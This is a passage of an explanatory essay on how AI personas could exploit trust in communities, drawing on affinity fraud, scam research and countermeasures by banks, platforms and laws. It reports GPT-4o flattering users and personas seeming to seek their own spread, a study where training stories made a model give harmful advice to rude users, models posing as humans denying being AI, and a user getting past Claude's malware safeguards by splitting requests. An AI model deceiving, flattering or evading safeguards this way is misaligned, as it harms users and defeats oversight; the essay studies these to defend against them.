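In *The Rise of Parasitic AI* (2025), an essay on the forum LessWrong, Adele Lopez describes people who came to believe that their chatbot had woken up as a distinct being. She drew mostly on posts by these users and their chatbots on Reddit and elsewhere. Most of the cases began in the spring of 2025 and involved GPT-4o. The personas tended to use mystical language, especially about spirals and recursion.

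Some users posted "seeds", Lopez's term for texts meant to bring out a similar persona in another person's chatbot. Others posted "spores", which preserved a persona so that someone could restart it later. Users founded forums and chat groups for their personas, and some campaigned for AI rights. Lopez calls the personas parasitic because they seemed to use people's time and devotion to keep themselves going. She thought the people most at risk were heavy users of psychedelics or cannabis, people with a mental illness or brain injury, and people already drawn to mysticism.

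The essay is a useful record of something that nobody had documented well, but it can't show how common it was. Lopez could find only people who posted, not those who had the same kind of conversation and lost interest without posting. The list of risk factors has the same weakness, since it depends on what people chose to reveal about themselves, and Lopez didn't compare them with other heavy users of ChatGPT. Chatbots also wrote many of the posts, so it is hard to tell which users believed what the posts said and which were enjoying a story.

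Personas can seem to want to reproduce even when they want nothing. Suppose 100 users each post a prompt that produces a persona, 200 people see each post, and 1% of them try the prompt. Each post then brings in two new users. If 40% of new users post the prompt themselves, each post leads to an average of 0.8 new posts, and after ten rounds there are only about 11 new posts per round. If a slightly different wording gets 60% of them to post it, each post leads to 1.2 new posts, and the tenth round has about 620. Someone visiting the forum then would see almost only the wording that more people repost. Chain letters that threaten bad luck survive in the same way.

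The similarities between personas have ordinary explanations too. Thousands of people were talking to the same model, so two strangers who asked it about its hidden self could both get answers about spirals without having read each other's posts. GPT-4o also tended to agree with its users, including those who hoped to meet an awakened being. From April 2025, ChatGPT could draw on a user's earlier conversations, which would have helped a persona last from one day to the next.

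The posts could also influence later models if developers train on them. In *Story Imprinting* (2026), researchers trained GPT-4.1 on 6,000 short stories about people giving advice. In 100 of the stories, a helpful character responded to an insult with subtly harmful advice. The trained model then did the same in 16% of conversations with rude users, and never with polite ones. It picked up habits most readily from characters that resembled it. Posts about a kind, wise chatbot that asks its friends to spread the word might therefore have some effect on later chatbots with a similar character. But the harmful stories made up 1.7% of the training set, and any forum's posts would be a far smaller share of the text that developers collect from the whole internet.

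None of these explanations rules out that a model had an aim of its own. Researchers could learn more by giving several companies' models the seeds and, in separate conversations, equally mystical texts that don't mention spreading anything. If the models asked users to spread the persona only after reading the seeds, they would mostly be following instructions. If they also asked after the other texts, the tendency would have to come from the models themselves, perhaps from their training.

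Of the three ways an AI system might misuse trust without a fraudster, only this one has produced communities. A user who posts a seed is in some ways like a Wincapita sponsor, since both sincerely recommend something that seems to have worked for them. But Wincapita's members were friends before they heard of the club, while these users mostly met because of the personas, and nobody collected their savings.

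### How far the comparison with affinity fraud holds

| | Affinity fraudster | Company that profits from attachment | Model trained on approval | Persona that users spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intent to deceive | Yes | Sometimes | Not needed | Not needed |
| Who gains | The fraudster | The company | The developer, if ratings rise | Hard to say |
| What people lose | Mostly money | Money, time, private data | Accurate advice | Time, sometimes relationships |
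| What exposure costs | Prison, and a place in the group | Customers | Retraining or withdrawal | Very little |

Money is the main loss in affinity fraud, but for AI systems the best evidence concerns private data and time. So far there is much less reason to worry about people's votes. The assistant that argued about basic income for eight weeks hardly changed its users' views, although they had come to trust it. Dependence is harder to assess because it has no obvious counterpart in fraud. People missed GPT-4o in a way that investors don't usually miss a Ponzi scheme itself.

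If nobody gains, there may be nobody to hold responsible. Leibo and colleagues imagine an AI system that earns enough to pay for its own servers and keeps running for years after its owner has died. They point out that when a ship's owner is absent, courts can already seize and sell the ship itself. None of the cases above involves such an AI system. The seeds come closest, because anyone can post one and no company controls where it goes.

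A bad reputation is also less likely to follow a model than a person. Leor Moshe had one name in Toms River, and once people there knew what he had done, he couldn't easily start again. A model can appear as Brother Thomas in one parish and as a cheerful aunt in a parents' group. People misled by Brother Thomas have no way to warn the parents, and may not know that the same model is behind both personas.

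A single model can serve thousands of communities at once, so one error could mislead all of them. Suppose 1,000 parishes each have a separate adviser, and each adviser has a 1% chance of approving a certain kind of fraudulent investment. About ten parishes will get bad advice, and the other 990 can warn them. Now suppose all 1,000 use the same model, which also has a 1% chance of getting it wrong. The average number of misled parishes is still ten, but there is a 99% chance that none get bad advice and a 1% chance that all of them do, leaving no parish to notice the mistake. Real assistants would fall somewhere in between, since their instructions differ and people phrase questions differently. A member who asks her own chatbot for a second opinion may also be consulting the same model that advised her parish.

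A developer can correct every copy of a model at once, whereas nobody can correct a rumour about a good investment for everyone who has heard it. OpenAI, for example, withdrew the flattering version of GPT-4o within days.

There is a good case that comparing AI systems to fraudsters is misleading. Fraud means lying on purpose for gain. A fraudster changes his story when someone becomes suspicious, moves the money and runs. People who see a chatbot as a swindler will watch for greed and secrecy, but a model that learned harmful behavior in training may show neither. They may also see exploitation in a product that others reasonably enjoy, and De Freitas and colleagues cite research in which AI companions made people less lonely. Most importantly, affinity fraud uses trust that a group already has, and almost none of this evidence involves such a group. Companion users talk in private, and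 the users whom Williams and colleagues simulated never met each other. A slot machine may be a better comparison, since it keeps people playing without any appeal to group membership.

The slot machine is probably the better comparison for companion apps. But the critic is thinking of the person who organises a fraud, and most people who spread one don't intend to deceive anybody. Steve Atwater and Wincapita's sponsors apparently meant no harm, but people who relied on their word still lost money. If a parish's AI assistant wrongly tells a widow that her cousin's fund looks sound, she could lose her savings just as she could by trusting a sincere pastor, even though the assistant had no motive to deceive her.

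So the comparison fits the endorser much better than the organiser, though still imperfectly. A pastor may have his own retirement money in the fund, which gives him a reason to worry about it. When he learns that he was wrong, he can use the Sunday service to tell everyone he advised. The assistant will say nothing more to the widow unless she asks again or somebody at the parish has kept a record of what it told her.

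## What communities can do, and how well it works

If a parish's AI assistant gives a widow bad advice about a fund, somebody else has to notice in time. Criminologists call a person who can interrupt an offence a capable guardian. This could be the widow's daughter, the parish treasurer or, on an online forum, a moderator who spots a stranger handing out investment tips. A related idea, situational prevention, is to change the setting to make an offence harder, riskier or less rewarding, as shops do when they keep cigarettes behind the counter.

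### Guardians and settings in a community

Affinity fraudsters often win over the guardians first. A pastor who has put his own savings into a scheme is poorly placed to protect his congregation from it. According to *The Liminality of Fraud* (Harding, Cooper and colleagues, 2024), a paper written partly by people who have committed fraud, fraudsters also pose as guardians by offering to guide victims through something unfamiliar. They also look for in-between settings where the rules are unclear and nobody is in charge. Coffee after a church service is probably an example, since it is neither worship nor business and nobody expects to see audited accounts. The paper is based on case studies and experience, so it suggests where to look for fraud but doesn't show what prevents it.

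A congregation could ban sales pitches at its events, stop giving its directory to visitors, and print the number of its only donation account in every bulletin. A forum could stop new accounts from sending private messages for a month, or admit only people whom an existing member has met. That last rule would keep out most fake members, but it wouldn't show that a real member's investment offer is legitimate, and the Wincapita investment fraud had a similar rule.

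Fraudsters can also move elsewhere. Scam workers already move their targets from dating apps to private messaging, and a fraudster who can't pitch in the church hall can invite people to lunch. Moving still puts him at a disadvantage, because fewer people see him with the pastor.

These measures are inexpensive, but there is little strong evidence that they work. *Organisational Fraud Prevention (Evidence Based)*, an online guide to the research, notes that many studies have looked at fraud prevention in organisations but very few provide robust evidence.

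### Lessons about fraud

Researchers have tested fraud education more carefully. For *Can Educational Interventions Reduce Susceptibility to Financial Fraud* (2021), Burke, Kieffer and colleagues randomly divided 1,976 American adults into three groups. One watched a three-minute video about investment fraud, one read the same information, and one got no lesson. The lesson described five techniques: promising enormous returns, posing as an expert, claiming that people like you have already invested, creating urgency, and doing small favours so that people feel indebted.

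Participants then read two fraudulent pitches and one from a real brokerage, and rated from 1 to 10 how likely they would be to invest if they had the money. Three months later, half of those who had received a lesson got the other version as a reminder. Everyone rated pitches again after six months.

| Group | Fraudulent pitches, straight after | Legitimate pitch, straight after | Fraudulent pitches, six months later |
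|---|---|---|---|
| No lesson | 5.41 | 5.14 | 5.8 |
| Text only | 3.03 | 4.51 | 5.6 |
| Video only | 3.21 | 4.80 | 5.7 |
| Lesson and reminder | – | – | 5.2 |

At first, the lessons reduced interest in the frauds by about 40%. Six months later, a single lesson had no detectable effect, but a lesson with a reminder still reduced interest by about 10%. Even people who got the reminder rated the frauds higher than the legitimate investments (5.2 versus 4.6).

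Burke and colleagues conclude that the effect lasts if people get a reminder, but their design can't quite show this. People who got a reminder took the final test three months after their latest lesson, while the others took it six months after theirs. Nobody was tested three months after a single lesson, so the effect of one lesson might last that long too. Either way, a congregation would do well to repeat the lesson several times a year and not expect too much from it.

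The lasting benefit went mainly to people who already knew more about finance or scored higher on tests of reasoning and vocabulary. In the lowest third on those tests, the reminder had no detectable effect. Six months later, people in that third who had only read the text were less worried about losing money in the frauds than the untaught group was. The video didn't have this drawback. *Multimodal anti fraud education improves cognitive emotional and behavioral engagement* (2025), a study of 220 people aged 60 and over, also found that video worked better than text for understanding and for people's intentions to protect themselves. A congregation with many older members should probably show the video.

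But these studies measured intentions, not losses, and nobody in them risked any money. Burke and colleagues also used pitches from strangers on a screen. Someone who has learned to distrust the claim that "people like you have already invested" will find that lesson harder to apply when the claim is true and comes from a cousin.

### Warning people in advance

Scheibe and colleagues (2014) came closer to measuring real behaviour by staging a scam. According to the Stanford Center on Longevity's *Forewarning Reduces Fraud Susceptibility in Vulnerable Consumers*, all the participants had fallen for telemarketing fraud before. Older AARP volunteers phoned some of them to warn them about a particular type of scam. Two or four weeks later, a research assistant rang, told them they qualified for a government grant, and offered to send a package with an invoice for a $279 service fee.

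People who had been warned were less likely to accept without hesitation, even if the warning was about a different scam. A warning about the same scam also produced more flat refusals, but it had stopped working by the fourth week. The warning about a different scam still worked then, though it also led more people to accept with doubts. People who accept with doubts still get the invoice, and the experiment ended before anyone could pay it, so it didn't measure whether they would have paid.

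Knowing about a scam is often not enough. Daiku, Kugihara and colleagues (2020), in *Effective forewarning requires central route processing*, cite a Japanese police survey in which 70.7% of scam victims had already known how the scammers operated. (This doesn't show that warnings are useless, because the people whom a warning saved weren't in a survey of victims.)

To find out what goes wrong, they gave some participants an invented warning that con artists use white letters on a black background because it makes readers gullible. Everyone then saw an advertisement for bottled water in white letters on black. Among those who read the advertisement carefully, the warning raised their rating of how manipulative it was from 4.20 to 5.01 out of 7. Among those who had to do sums at the same time, the warning made almost no difference (4.35 without it, 4.47 with it). Afterwards, 76 of the 79 people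 who had read the warning recognised it. They apparently hadn't forgotten it, but many didn't think of it when they saw the advertisement. The analysis covered only 162 people, and judging an advertisement for bottled water is very different from deciding what to do with retirement savings. Still, someone whose friend is waiting for an answer over dinner is probably also too distracted to recall last month's talk on fraud.

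Friendliness can also make a warning ineffective. *A Review of Scam Prevention Messaging Research* (2024), by an advisory group to the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), describes an experiment in which a friendly researcher asked shoppers to fill in a questionnaire. Some shoppers saw a warning on every page never to share personal or bank information. These shoppers were not significantly less likely than the others to give their bank account number.

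The same review describes a more promising approach. People who made their own plan for ending a telemarketing call were less responsive to a staged one. Telling people to picture a masked robber at the door whenever the phone rang didn't help. A congregation could therefore have members practise a sentence such as "I never decide about money on the day", which they could say to a friend without accusing him of anything.

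However, the review found few direct tests of messages about scams. It also covers only fraud by strangers, because its authors consider financial exploitation by people the victim knows to be a very different problem. This excludes many cases of affinity fraud, since the victim often knows the fraudster.

### Reaching people who are already paying

In Western Australia, Project Sunbird warns people after they have started to pay. Police examine records of money going to Benin, Ghana, Nigeria, Sierra Leone and Togo. According to WA ScamNet's *Operation/Project Sunbird*, police set aside ordinary transfers, such as business payments or money for relatives, and treat the remaining senders as possible victims. Most of these senders turn out to be in a fake relationship with someone they met online. The household then gets a letter saying that someone there may be the target of a scam. If the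 payments continue, the sender gets a second letter, addressed by name.

WA ScamNet's *2015 Scams Review* counts 4,708 letters sent since 2013. In the 2014–15 evaluation, 78% of people stopped sending money to those countries in the three months after a first letter, and 72% were still not sending any at a later check. After a second letter, the figures were 62% and 50%.

The project had no comparison group, so these figures include people who would have stopped anyway. Some victims run out of money, work out the truth or hear it from a relative, and some scammers lose interest. If 78 of every 100 recipients stop after getting a letter, but 60 would have stopped without one, the letter accounts for 18 of the 78.

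Others may only have seemed to stop sending money. Cross (2016), in *Fraudsters change tactics as a crackdown cuts some losses*, supports the project but points out that it tracks money sent to only five countries. Scammers had begun to ask for money through other countries, Australian bank accounts and prepaid cards, so the project would count a woman who paid into an Australian account as a success.

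Unlike Sunbird, an American trial had a comparison group. Postal inspectors had intercepted envelopes of money that people were sending to mail scams, such as fake prize draws. Langton, Preble and colleagues (2023), in *Mass Marketing Elder Fraud Intervention*, randomly divided 2,253 of the return addresses into three groups and counted the addresses from which someone sent money to another scam over the next four months.

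| What the household received | Addresses | Paid another scam |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 766 | 28.6% |
| One letter with advice | 763 | 26.2% |
| The letter, a brochure and four further mailings | 724 | 23.5% |

About 71% of the households that received nothing were not caught paying again. This was a different kind of fraud in a different country, so the 71% can't simply be subtracted from Sunbird's 78%. But it shows that a high proportion of victims can appear to stop without a letter.

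The effect of the single letter was small enough to be due to chance. The repeated mailings reduced the share of paying households on the mailing list by five percentage points. *Calling all fraud fighters!* (Langton, DeLiema and colleagues, 2026) reports a p-value of 0.029 for this reduction, and the data are consistent with a true reduction of anywhere from less than one point to nearly ten. The last mailing went out in early May and the monitoring ended in July, so the trial can't show whether the effect lasted more than a few months after the mailings.

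*The effectiveness of a Fraud Fighter counter-messaging campaign* (Langton and DeLiema, 2025) describes the result as a 22% reduction in risk. The full report gives the correct figure, 17.9%. The 22% seems to come from dividing the five-point difference by the lower rate (23.5%) instead of the higher one.

The mailings seem to have worked least well on the people who paid most often. Among long-term victims, 11.7% of those who received the mailings paid exactly once more, compared with 17.7% of those who received nothing, but about 2% of each group paid six or more times. This matters because a few victims lose most of the money. In the seized records of four mail scams with nearly 1.4 million victims, the 9% who had paid more than 20 times accounted for 62% of losses.

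Even so, this is the best evidence in the field, because it is based on real payments. In a survey after the trial, about 85% of those who answered the question wanted another alert if they fell for a scam again. About 70% hadn't talked to anyone about the fraud, so an official letter may be the only outside warning they get.

It would be difficult to send similar letters to victims of affinity fraud, because a cheque to a fellow parishioner doesn't stand out the way an envelope addressed to a known scammer does.

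### Measures against affinity fraud itself

Investor advice and past cases suggest several other measures, but none appears to have been tested against affinity fraud in a controlled trial. *What Really Works in Preventing Fraud Against Older Adults*, a summary by the anti-scam alliance GASA of a 2026 study of practitioners' views, recommends personalised education from trusted sources but says better evaluation is "badly needed".

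**Warnings from trusted members.** In a survey cited by the FTC's advisory group, 41% of adults had learned about scams by word of mouth, second only to news stories at 55%. The volunteers in Scheibe and colleagues' experiment were closer in age to many of the people they warned than most officials would be, but nobody compared them with officials. A member who lost money in an earlier fraud might be the most convincing speaker, but she will have a harder time if the current scheme is still paying, because some of her listeners will have received money that month.

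**A check by someone outside the group.** Harvey and colleagues found that the British investors who backed out before paying tended to be sceptical and to know people with financial experience. With only 31 interviews, we can't tell whether these contacts protected them or cautious people are more likely to have such contacts. But fraudsters evidently thought the contacts mattered, since they tried to cut some victims off from them.

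An outside check has to produce a clear answer, which Kenneth, the retired academic, didn't get from the UK regulator. Deciding on the questions beforehand would help: whether the seller has a licence, which independent institution holds the money, and whether the auditor confirms having signed the accounts. A congregation could then agree that "we can't confirm that" counts as a no. This would also rule out some honest small businesses, but their owners could still borrow from people who know they are taking a risk.

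**Separating endorsement from investment.** A leader can announce that he will never recommend an investment, accept a fee for an introduction or let anyone sell from the pulpit. If he invests, he keeps it to himself. Members lose any good tips he might have had, but they no longer have to guess whether he checked an investment before endorsing it. The rule is also easy to enforce, because anyone can recognize a sales pitch without knowing whether the investment is sound.

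Members who fear shame or the loss of their friends need a confidential way to report doubts. In a group of 30 investors, a few details may identify the person who complained, so the report should go to someone outside the group, such as a lawyer or a regulator. A lawyer could also hold a report until a second member names the same person, then put the two in touch if both agree. That would help people who each think they are the only one with doubts. But members keep making payments while the lawyer waits for a second report, so a member who has evidence of theft should go straight to the authorities.

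**Rewards for whistleblowers.** If someone's information leads to an SEC case with sanctions of more than $1 million, the agency can pay that person 10% to 30% of the money it collects. The award comes from a separate fund, so it doesn't reduce what victims get back. Many affinity frauds are large enough to qualify, since the typical Ponzi scheme in Deason and colleagues' records took far more than $1 million. However, the organiser may have spent most of the money before anyone tries to collect it, which would reduce the award. A reward would probably appeal more to a paid recruiter or a bookkeeper than to an ordinary member, whose neighbours might accuse her of betraying them.

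### Rules for AI personas in a community

No trials have tested rules for AI personas in communities, so the five rules below are inferences from the evidence on human fraud and on AI in private conversations.

1. A named person is responsible for the persona. In a parish, this would be someone who has read the assistant's instructions, can change them, and can be reached by phone.
2. The persona never asks for money, gives out account details or recommends an investment, even for a good cause. If a parishioner wants to donate to the roof fund, it tells her to look in the printed bulletin.
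3. Members confirm anything that involves money through a second channel, and they choose the channel. The call that John Bennett offered New Era's charities was no protection, because he had chosen whom they would ring. A phone number that the member had before the request arrived is much safer.
4. Someone who works for neither the community nor the supplier reviews the persona regularly, and again after every major update.
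5. The responsible person can switch the persona off the same day and contact the people it advised.

The second rule, that the assistant may never ask for money, probably gives the most protection for the least effort. Under this rule, a parishioner can recognise any request as a sign that something has gone wrong, even if she knows nothing about AI or finance. If the assistant were allowed to collect for the church roof, she would have to judge whether each request was genuine.

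It also makes the outside review easier. Suppose a fault makes the assistant approve a bad investment in one in every 100 conversations about money. A reviewer who tries 20 conversations will miss the fault 82% of the time, and would need about 300 for a 95% chance of seeing it. But if the assistant has to decline every question about investments, the reviewer can look for any answer, good or bad, and those are likely to be far more common. If a thief had changed the account number for donations, the first test would reveal it.

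The fifth rule requires the parish to keep records that fraudsters would also want. As a compromise, the parish could keep only the conversations that mention money, limit access to the responsible person, and delete them after a year. Some parishioners may also object to losing the persona, so the parish should explain from the start that it may have to switch the persona off.

None of this would stop an undisclosed fake member, whose operator has no reason to follow the rules. A ban on AI-generated comments didn't stop the Zurich researchers on Reddit. A community can partly avoid this problem by applying the rule about money to everyone. If no account in a parents' group may promote an investment or ask for a transfer, the moderators don't have to work out which newcomers are human. A persona can still make its offer in a private message, so members have to know that the rule covers those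 too.

### Whether suspicion does more harm than fraud

One serious objection is that this checking would damage the trust that makes a community worth belonging to. Neighbours who trust each other can lend money without a contract, and a new immigrant may have nobody else to borrow from. If members treat every offer as a possible fraud, some honest people will go without help.

Some evidence supports this worry. Straight after Burke and colleagues' lessons, participants were also less interested in the legitimate investment, by 0.3 to 0.6 points out of 10. This drop was much smaller than the drop for the frauds, and it was no longer detectable six months later, even among people who had received the reminder. In an experiment with small businesses in Nigeria, timely lessons about fraud increased trust in digital financial services and made people expect to use them more (Byrne, Putman and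 colleagues, 2024, *Navigating the Rise in Non-Institutional Digital Fraud*). People who can recognise an impostor may feel safer dealing with the real company. But trusting a payment app is different from trusting a neighbour, and neither experiment measured how members of a community felt about each other.

Fraud also damages trust among people who had nothing to do with it. *Trust Busting* (Gurun, Stoffman and Yonker, 2018) used the addresses of Bernard Madoff's victims to compare places his Ponzi scheme hit harder with places it hit less. After the scheme collapsed in December 2008, people in the harder-hit places withdrew money from investment advisers and put more into banks. Advisers there were also more likely to close. The pattern suggested that the loss of trust had spread through social networks from victims to people who knew them. Clients withdrew less from advisers who also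 helped with financial planning, which can build trust.

The study is good evidence that a large fraud can drive clients away from honest advisers. It measures where people put their money, not whether they still trusted the other members of their synagogue or golf club. Some of the withdrawals may have been sensible, if Madoff's clients and their friends realised how little they knew about their own advisers. The Kenyan brokerage fraud drove away Kikuyu clients less than clients from rival ethnic groups. A fraud can therefore damage trust between groups while leaving trust within a group largely intact, and a group that keeps trusting in the same way is easy to defraud again.

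Nobody has compared the harm from a fraud with the harm from the checks that might have prevented it. The harm from checks probably depends on how a community introduces them. A treasurer who asks only one member for audited accounts is accusing that member of something. Many churches have two people count the collection every Sunday, and the counters don't take offence, because the rule predates them and applies to whoever does the job.

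## What platforms, payment firms and laws can do

Platforms and banks can sometimes see signs of fraud that a group's members can't. A parents' group can ban investment pitches, but its members can't see that one operator runs thirty of the accounts in their chat, or that one mother is about to send him her savings. Anyone who uses AI personas to defraud a group has to open accounts, hold conversations and collect money, and a company outside the group has a chance to stop the fraud at each step. If none does, the law determines who bears the loss.

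### Checking who opens an account

The simplest check is to ask new users for a passport or driving licence. This puts off some impostors and gives the police a name afterwards. But Gressel and colleagues learned from insiders that scam workers set up profiles with identities they buy, often for $70 to $100 each. At those prices, thirty fake members would cost at most $3,000. The average investment scam in Britain took about £14,900 in 2025, according to figures in the *Annual Fraud Report 2026* from UK Finance, the banks' trade body, so one victim would cover that cost several times over.

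A proof-of-personhood system limits how many accounts each person can have, without naming anyone to the platform. An issuer, such as a government office or a company, first checks that an applicant is a real person who doesn't already have a credential. It might ask for a passport or, as the World project does, scan the applicant's irises. The applicant keeps the credential on her phone. When she joins a platform, the phone sends a mathematical proof that she holds a valid credential, without revealing which one. It also sends a code that is always the same for her on that platform, so the platform recognises the code if she tries to open a second account. Each platform receives a different code, so platforms can't use the codes to combine their records about her.

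An operator would then need thirty real people to create thirty fake members. However, the issuer has to store data, such as iris scans, to stop people from enrolling twice, and nobody can replace an iris after a leak. People without papers might be unable to enrol, which would be a particular problem for immigrant communities that rely on online groups.

People can also rent out their credentials. The studio behind the deceptive dating apps already paid real people to make video calls. Scam centres hold hundreds of trafficked workers, and a supervisor could force them to enrol for credentials.

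Even an honestly obtained personhood credential proves only that a real person opened the account, not who writes the messages. The owner can connect the account to a language model afterwards. Weekly face scans wouldn't prevent this, because the owner could sit for each scan and then let the model continue. Personhood checks would make large groups of fake members more expensive, but they can't show whether a particular member is honest. They would not have stopped Leor Moshe, who used his own name. The case for these checks still rests mostly on reasoning like this, not on measured falls in fraud.

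On companion apps, the company supplies the persona, so it can check only the users. *Findings from transparency notices on AI companion apps*, a report by Australia's online safety regulator, eSafety, covers four services between July and September 2025. None had robust age checks, and two had no staff dedicated to safety or moderation. Some of the companies have since made or promised improvements. The regulator was concerned with children, not fraud, but companies also need staff to read complaints from users whose companions start recommending a cryptocurrency.

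### Filters and links between accounts

Once a persona has an account, a platform can scan its messages. Gressel and colleagues tested three filters that companies offer to developers. They used GPT-4.1 to write 250 romance-baiting conversations, each lasting seven days with 30 to 50 turns a day, and had experts check a sample. They ran every message through the filters and counted a conversation as flagged if a filter flagged any message in it.

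| Type of conversation | Meta's Llama Guard 3 | OpenAI's Moderation API | Google's Perspective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tax scam | 97.6% flagged | 0% | 0% |
| Online shopping scam | 75.6% | 0% | 0% |
| Romance-baiting | 2.0% | 18.8% | 1.6% |
| Ordinary chat | 0.4% | 0.4% | 0% |

The filters flagged some of the romance-baiting conversations, but always for the wrong reason, so the researchers put the true detection rate at zero. In one case, a filter flagged a friendly remark about someone's awkwardness as harassment.

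OpenAI's filter flagged 47 romance-baiting conversations and only one ordinary chat, but mistaken flags alone could explain this difference. A conversation with about 280 turns gives a filter many chances to make a mistake, and one mistaken flag in about every 1,300 turns would be enough.

The test was also very hard because the conversations covered only first contact and trust-building, so a filter could have caught them only by treating friendliness as suspicious. Friends also ask whether you have eaten and how your father's operation went. The warning sign is a sequence in which a stranger becomes close within days, suggests moving to another app, mentions an investment and then asks for a payment. A filter that checks one message at a time can't detect this sequence. Anthropic found a similar weakness in its safeguards against malware. Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious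 requests from one Iranian user, but the safeguards worked less consistently when the user split the work into small tasks.

Gressel and colleagues therefore propose software that examines whole conversations, but they haven't tested it. Scammers often move their targets to another app before they mention money, so neither company would have the whole conversation. Services such as WhatsApp also encrypt messages so that only the people in the chat can read them, not the company. If a platform could read everything, it would also be reading many private conversations between real friends.

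Links between accounts may be more useful than the wording of messages, because a language model can vary its wording more easily than an operator can change servers, phones and bank details. The dating-app studio's conversations revealed little, but most of its accounts came through proxy networks, which Anthropic's general checks for account abuse often catch. The studio had also prepared for checks by the app stores. Its apps contained screen controls that were active only while Apple or Google was reviewing them, and it varied the names in its code so that the stores wouldn't link its more than 20 apps to one company.

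Investigators found this large network of AI personas, but only after it had reached thousands of users, and the case doesn't show how many other networks they miss. In a group chat, a platform might notice much sooner that thirty new members share a device or registered within the same hour, even if it can't read their messages.

### Telling people that they are talking to AI

Disclosure rules deal with a different problem, which is that people may not know they are talking to an AI. Even someone willing to talk to an AI may be entitled to know that it is one.

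In the European Union, Article 50 of the AI Act has applied since 2 August 2026. An amending regulation, the Digital Omnibus, delayed only some of the article's duties (Morgan Lewis, *EU AI Act's Transparency Rules*, 2026). According to EY's *AI Act and Digital Omnibus*, systems already on the market had until 2 December to add machine-readable marks to the content they generate, and that deadline has also passed.

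Under the article, companies that provide AI systems for direct contact with people must design them so that users know they are dealing with AI, unless it is obvious. Users must know this by the first interaction at the latest. In non-binding guidelines, the European Commission (2026) lists companions and social media bots among the systems covered. Calling a chatbot an "assistant" doesn't count as disclosure, and neither does a line in the terms and conditions. One clear notice is usually enough, but the Commission expects reminders where users may become attached or are getting financial advice. A system must also disclose that it is AI when someone asks.

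If European regulators enforce that last duty, commercial models should become less useful for impersonating people. When Gressel and colleagues asked models posing as humans whether they were AI, none of the 300 answers disclosed that they were. Scammers could still switch to models they run themselves.

An AI agent must also disclose who it is acting for. This might help a parishioner more than learning that it is software, especially if a supplier she has never heard of controls its instructions.

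The rule doesn't cover a message that a person has properly reviewed and sent. According to the guidelines, companies shouldn't avoid disclosure just because a person could have reviewed the message. Tapping a suggested reply, as the dating apps' paid workers did, therefore probably doesn't count as proper review, but only a court can settle that. The Act also exempts systems developed solely for scientific research, which might include the AI in an experiment like the one on Reddit.

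New York and California passed laws on AI companions in 2025. New York's law, in force since that November, requires operators to tell users that they aren't talking to a human, both at the start and at least every three hours in a continuing conversation. California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, requires a notice if a reasonable person might otherwise take the companion for human, and a reminder every three hours for users the operator knows are minors. Both laws also require operators to have a procedure for users who express thoughts of suicide. New York's attorney general can seek penalties, and Californians harmed by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation. A parish assistant that only answers questions about the food bank would probably fall outside both laws, because they exclude ordinary customer service.

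A gang that already commits fraud won't obey a law requiring it to label its personas as AI. Even when operators comply, a label may have little effect on persuasion, as the experiments with policy messages found. Nobody has tested whether reminding lonely users every three hours that they are talking to an AI makes them less likely to send money.

### Warnings, delays and bank staff

Banks can add friction, which is a delay, check or warning between the decision to pay and the payment. They can also see patterns that a victim doesn't notice or won't admit to. The averages below come from UK Finance's 2025 totals for authorised push payment scams, in which victims are tricked into sending a bank transfer themselves.

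| Type of scam | Cases | Payments per case | Loss per case | Share of losses returned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purchase | 175,809 | 1.5 | £670 | 78% |
| Investment | 14,893 | 3.8 | £14,900 | 48% |
| Romance | 6,335 | 9.7 | £6,200 | 67% |
| Impersonation of police or bank staff | 6,016 | 3.2 | £9,200 | 80% |

A romance scammer usually starts with small requests, so a bank that recognises the scam by the third payment could save the victim most of her money.

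Warnings seem to work better against some scams than others. Cases in which criminals posed as the police or a bank fell by about 80% between 2021 and 2025, and UK Finance thinks that publicity and warnings during payment probably explain the recent decline. Over the same period, romance scam cases nearly doubled and investment scam cases rose by 23%. These trends don't prove that warnings made the difference, since criminals may have changed tactics for other reasons. But a bank can say for certain that it will never ask customers to move money to a "safe account", while it can't be as certain that a fund recommended by a customer's cousin is a scam.

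British banks also check whether the name a customer types matches the name on the receiving account. This check catches some impostors, but a fraudster who really is a member of the congregation will pass it.

Banks can't simply block every payment that looks suspicious, because they would stop too many legitimate ones. Suppose a bank screens a million payments, of which 1,000 are fraudulent, and its test flags 80% of the frauds and 1% of the legitimate payments. Blocking every flagged payment would stop 800 frauds and 9,990 legitimate payments, more than twelve for every fraud. Some of the customers affected would lose a flat or fail to pay their staff on time.

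A delay does much less damage when the test is wrong. The bank could hold all 10,790 flagged payments for a day and phone the customers. If each call costs £20, the total is about £216,000. The average scam payment in UK Finance's figures was about £1,110, so the calls would prevent losses equal to their cost if roughly a quarter of the 800 victims changed their minds. (The £20 and the accuracy of the test are invented. If only 100 payments in a million were fraudulent, fewer than one alarm in a hundred would be real, and the calls would cost more than they could save.)

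Since October 2024, British banks with reasonable grounds to suspect fraud have been able to hold a payment for up to 72 hours longer than before. How much this helps depends on whom the customer talks to during the delay. He may reconsider after talking to his daughter, but if he calls the friend who recommended the investment, the friend will tell him that everything is fine.

The older approach is for bank staff to talk to the customer in person. Under Britain's Banking Protocol, staff who suspect a customer is being scammed alert the local police. In the first half of 2021, they made over 4,700 emergency calls and protected an average of £6,672 each time, according to UK Finance's *£32 million of fraud stopped by finance industry and police* (2021). Credit Connect's *£55m of fraud prevented by rapid response scheme* (2023) gives a total of £258.2 million in prevented fraud from the scheme's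 start in 2016 to 2022.

These totals assume that every customer would otherwise have lost the money. Some might have changed their minds anyway, and others may have sent it from home the next day. Branch staff also see very few scams now. Only about 1% of scam payments in 2025 went through a branch, although these made up 6% of the losses. Customers made almost four in five scam payments on a banking app, where nobody can see that they are upset or that someone on the phone is telling them what to type.

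### Getting the money back

Since October 2024, British payment firms have had to reimburse most victims of these scams, and the sending and receiving firms each pay half. The Payment Systems Regulator (2026) reports that by the end of March 2026 victims had got back £316 million, or 88% of the money in qualifying claims. Firms closed 82% of claims within five business days and rejected 3% because the customer hadn't taken enough care.

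The regulator sees no sign that people have become significantly more careless because they expect a refund. Its evidence is that firms reject few claims, but the rejection rate depends partly on how strict the firms are. Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026) cites a survey in which only 24% of consumers knew about the policy, so most people have had no reason to change their behaviour.

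Frontier Economics evaluated the first year of the rules for the regulator. The value of scams was about 21% lower than in 2023, a fall of £73 million a year. Reimbursement rose from 54% to 65% of losses. The 65% figure is lower than the regulator's 88% because it includes nearly all confirmed scams, even those that don't qualify under the rules. Individual firms reimbursed between 21% and 94%, although some of that range comes from differences in how they keep records.

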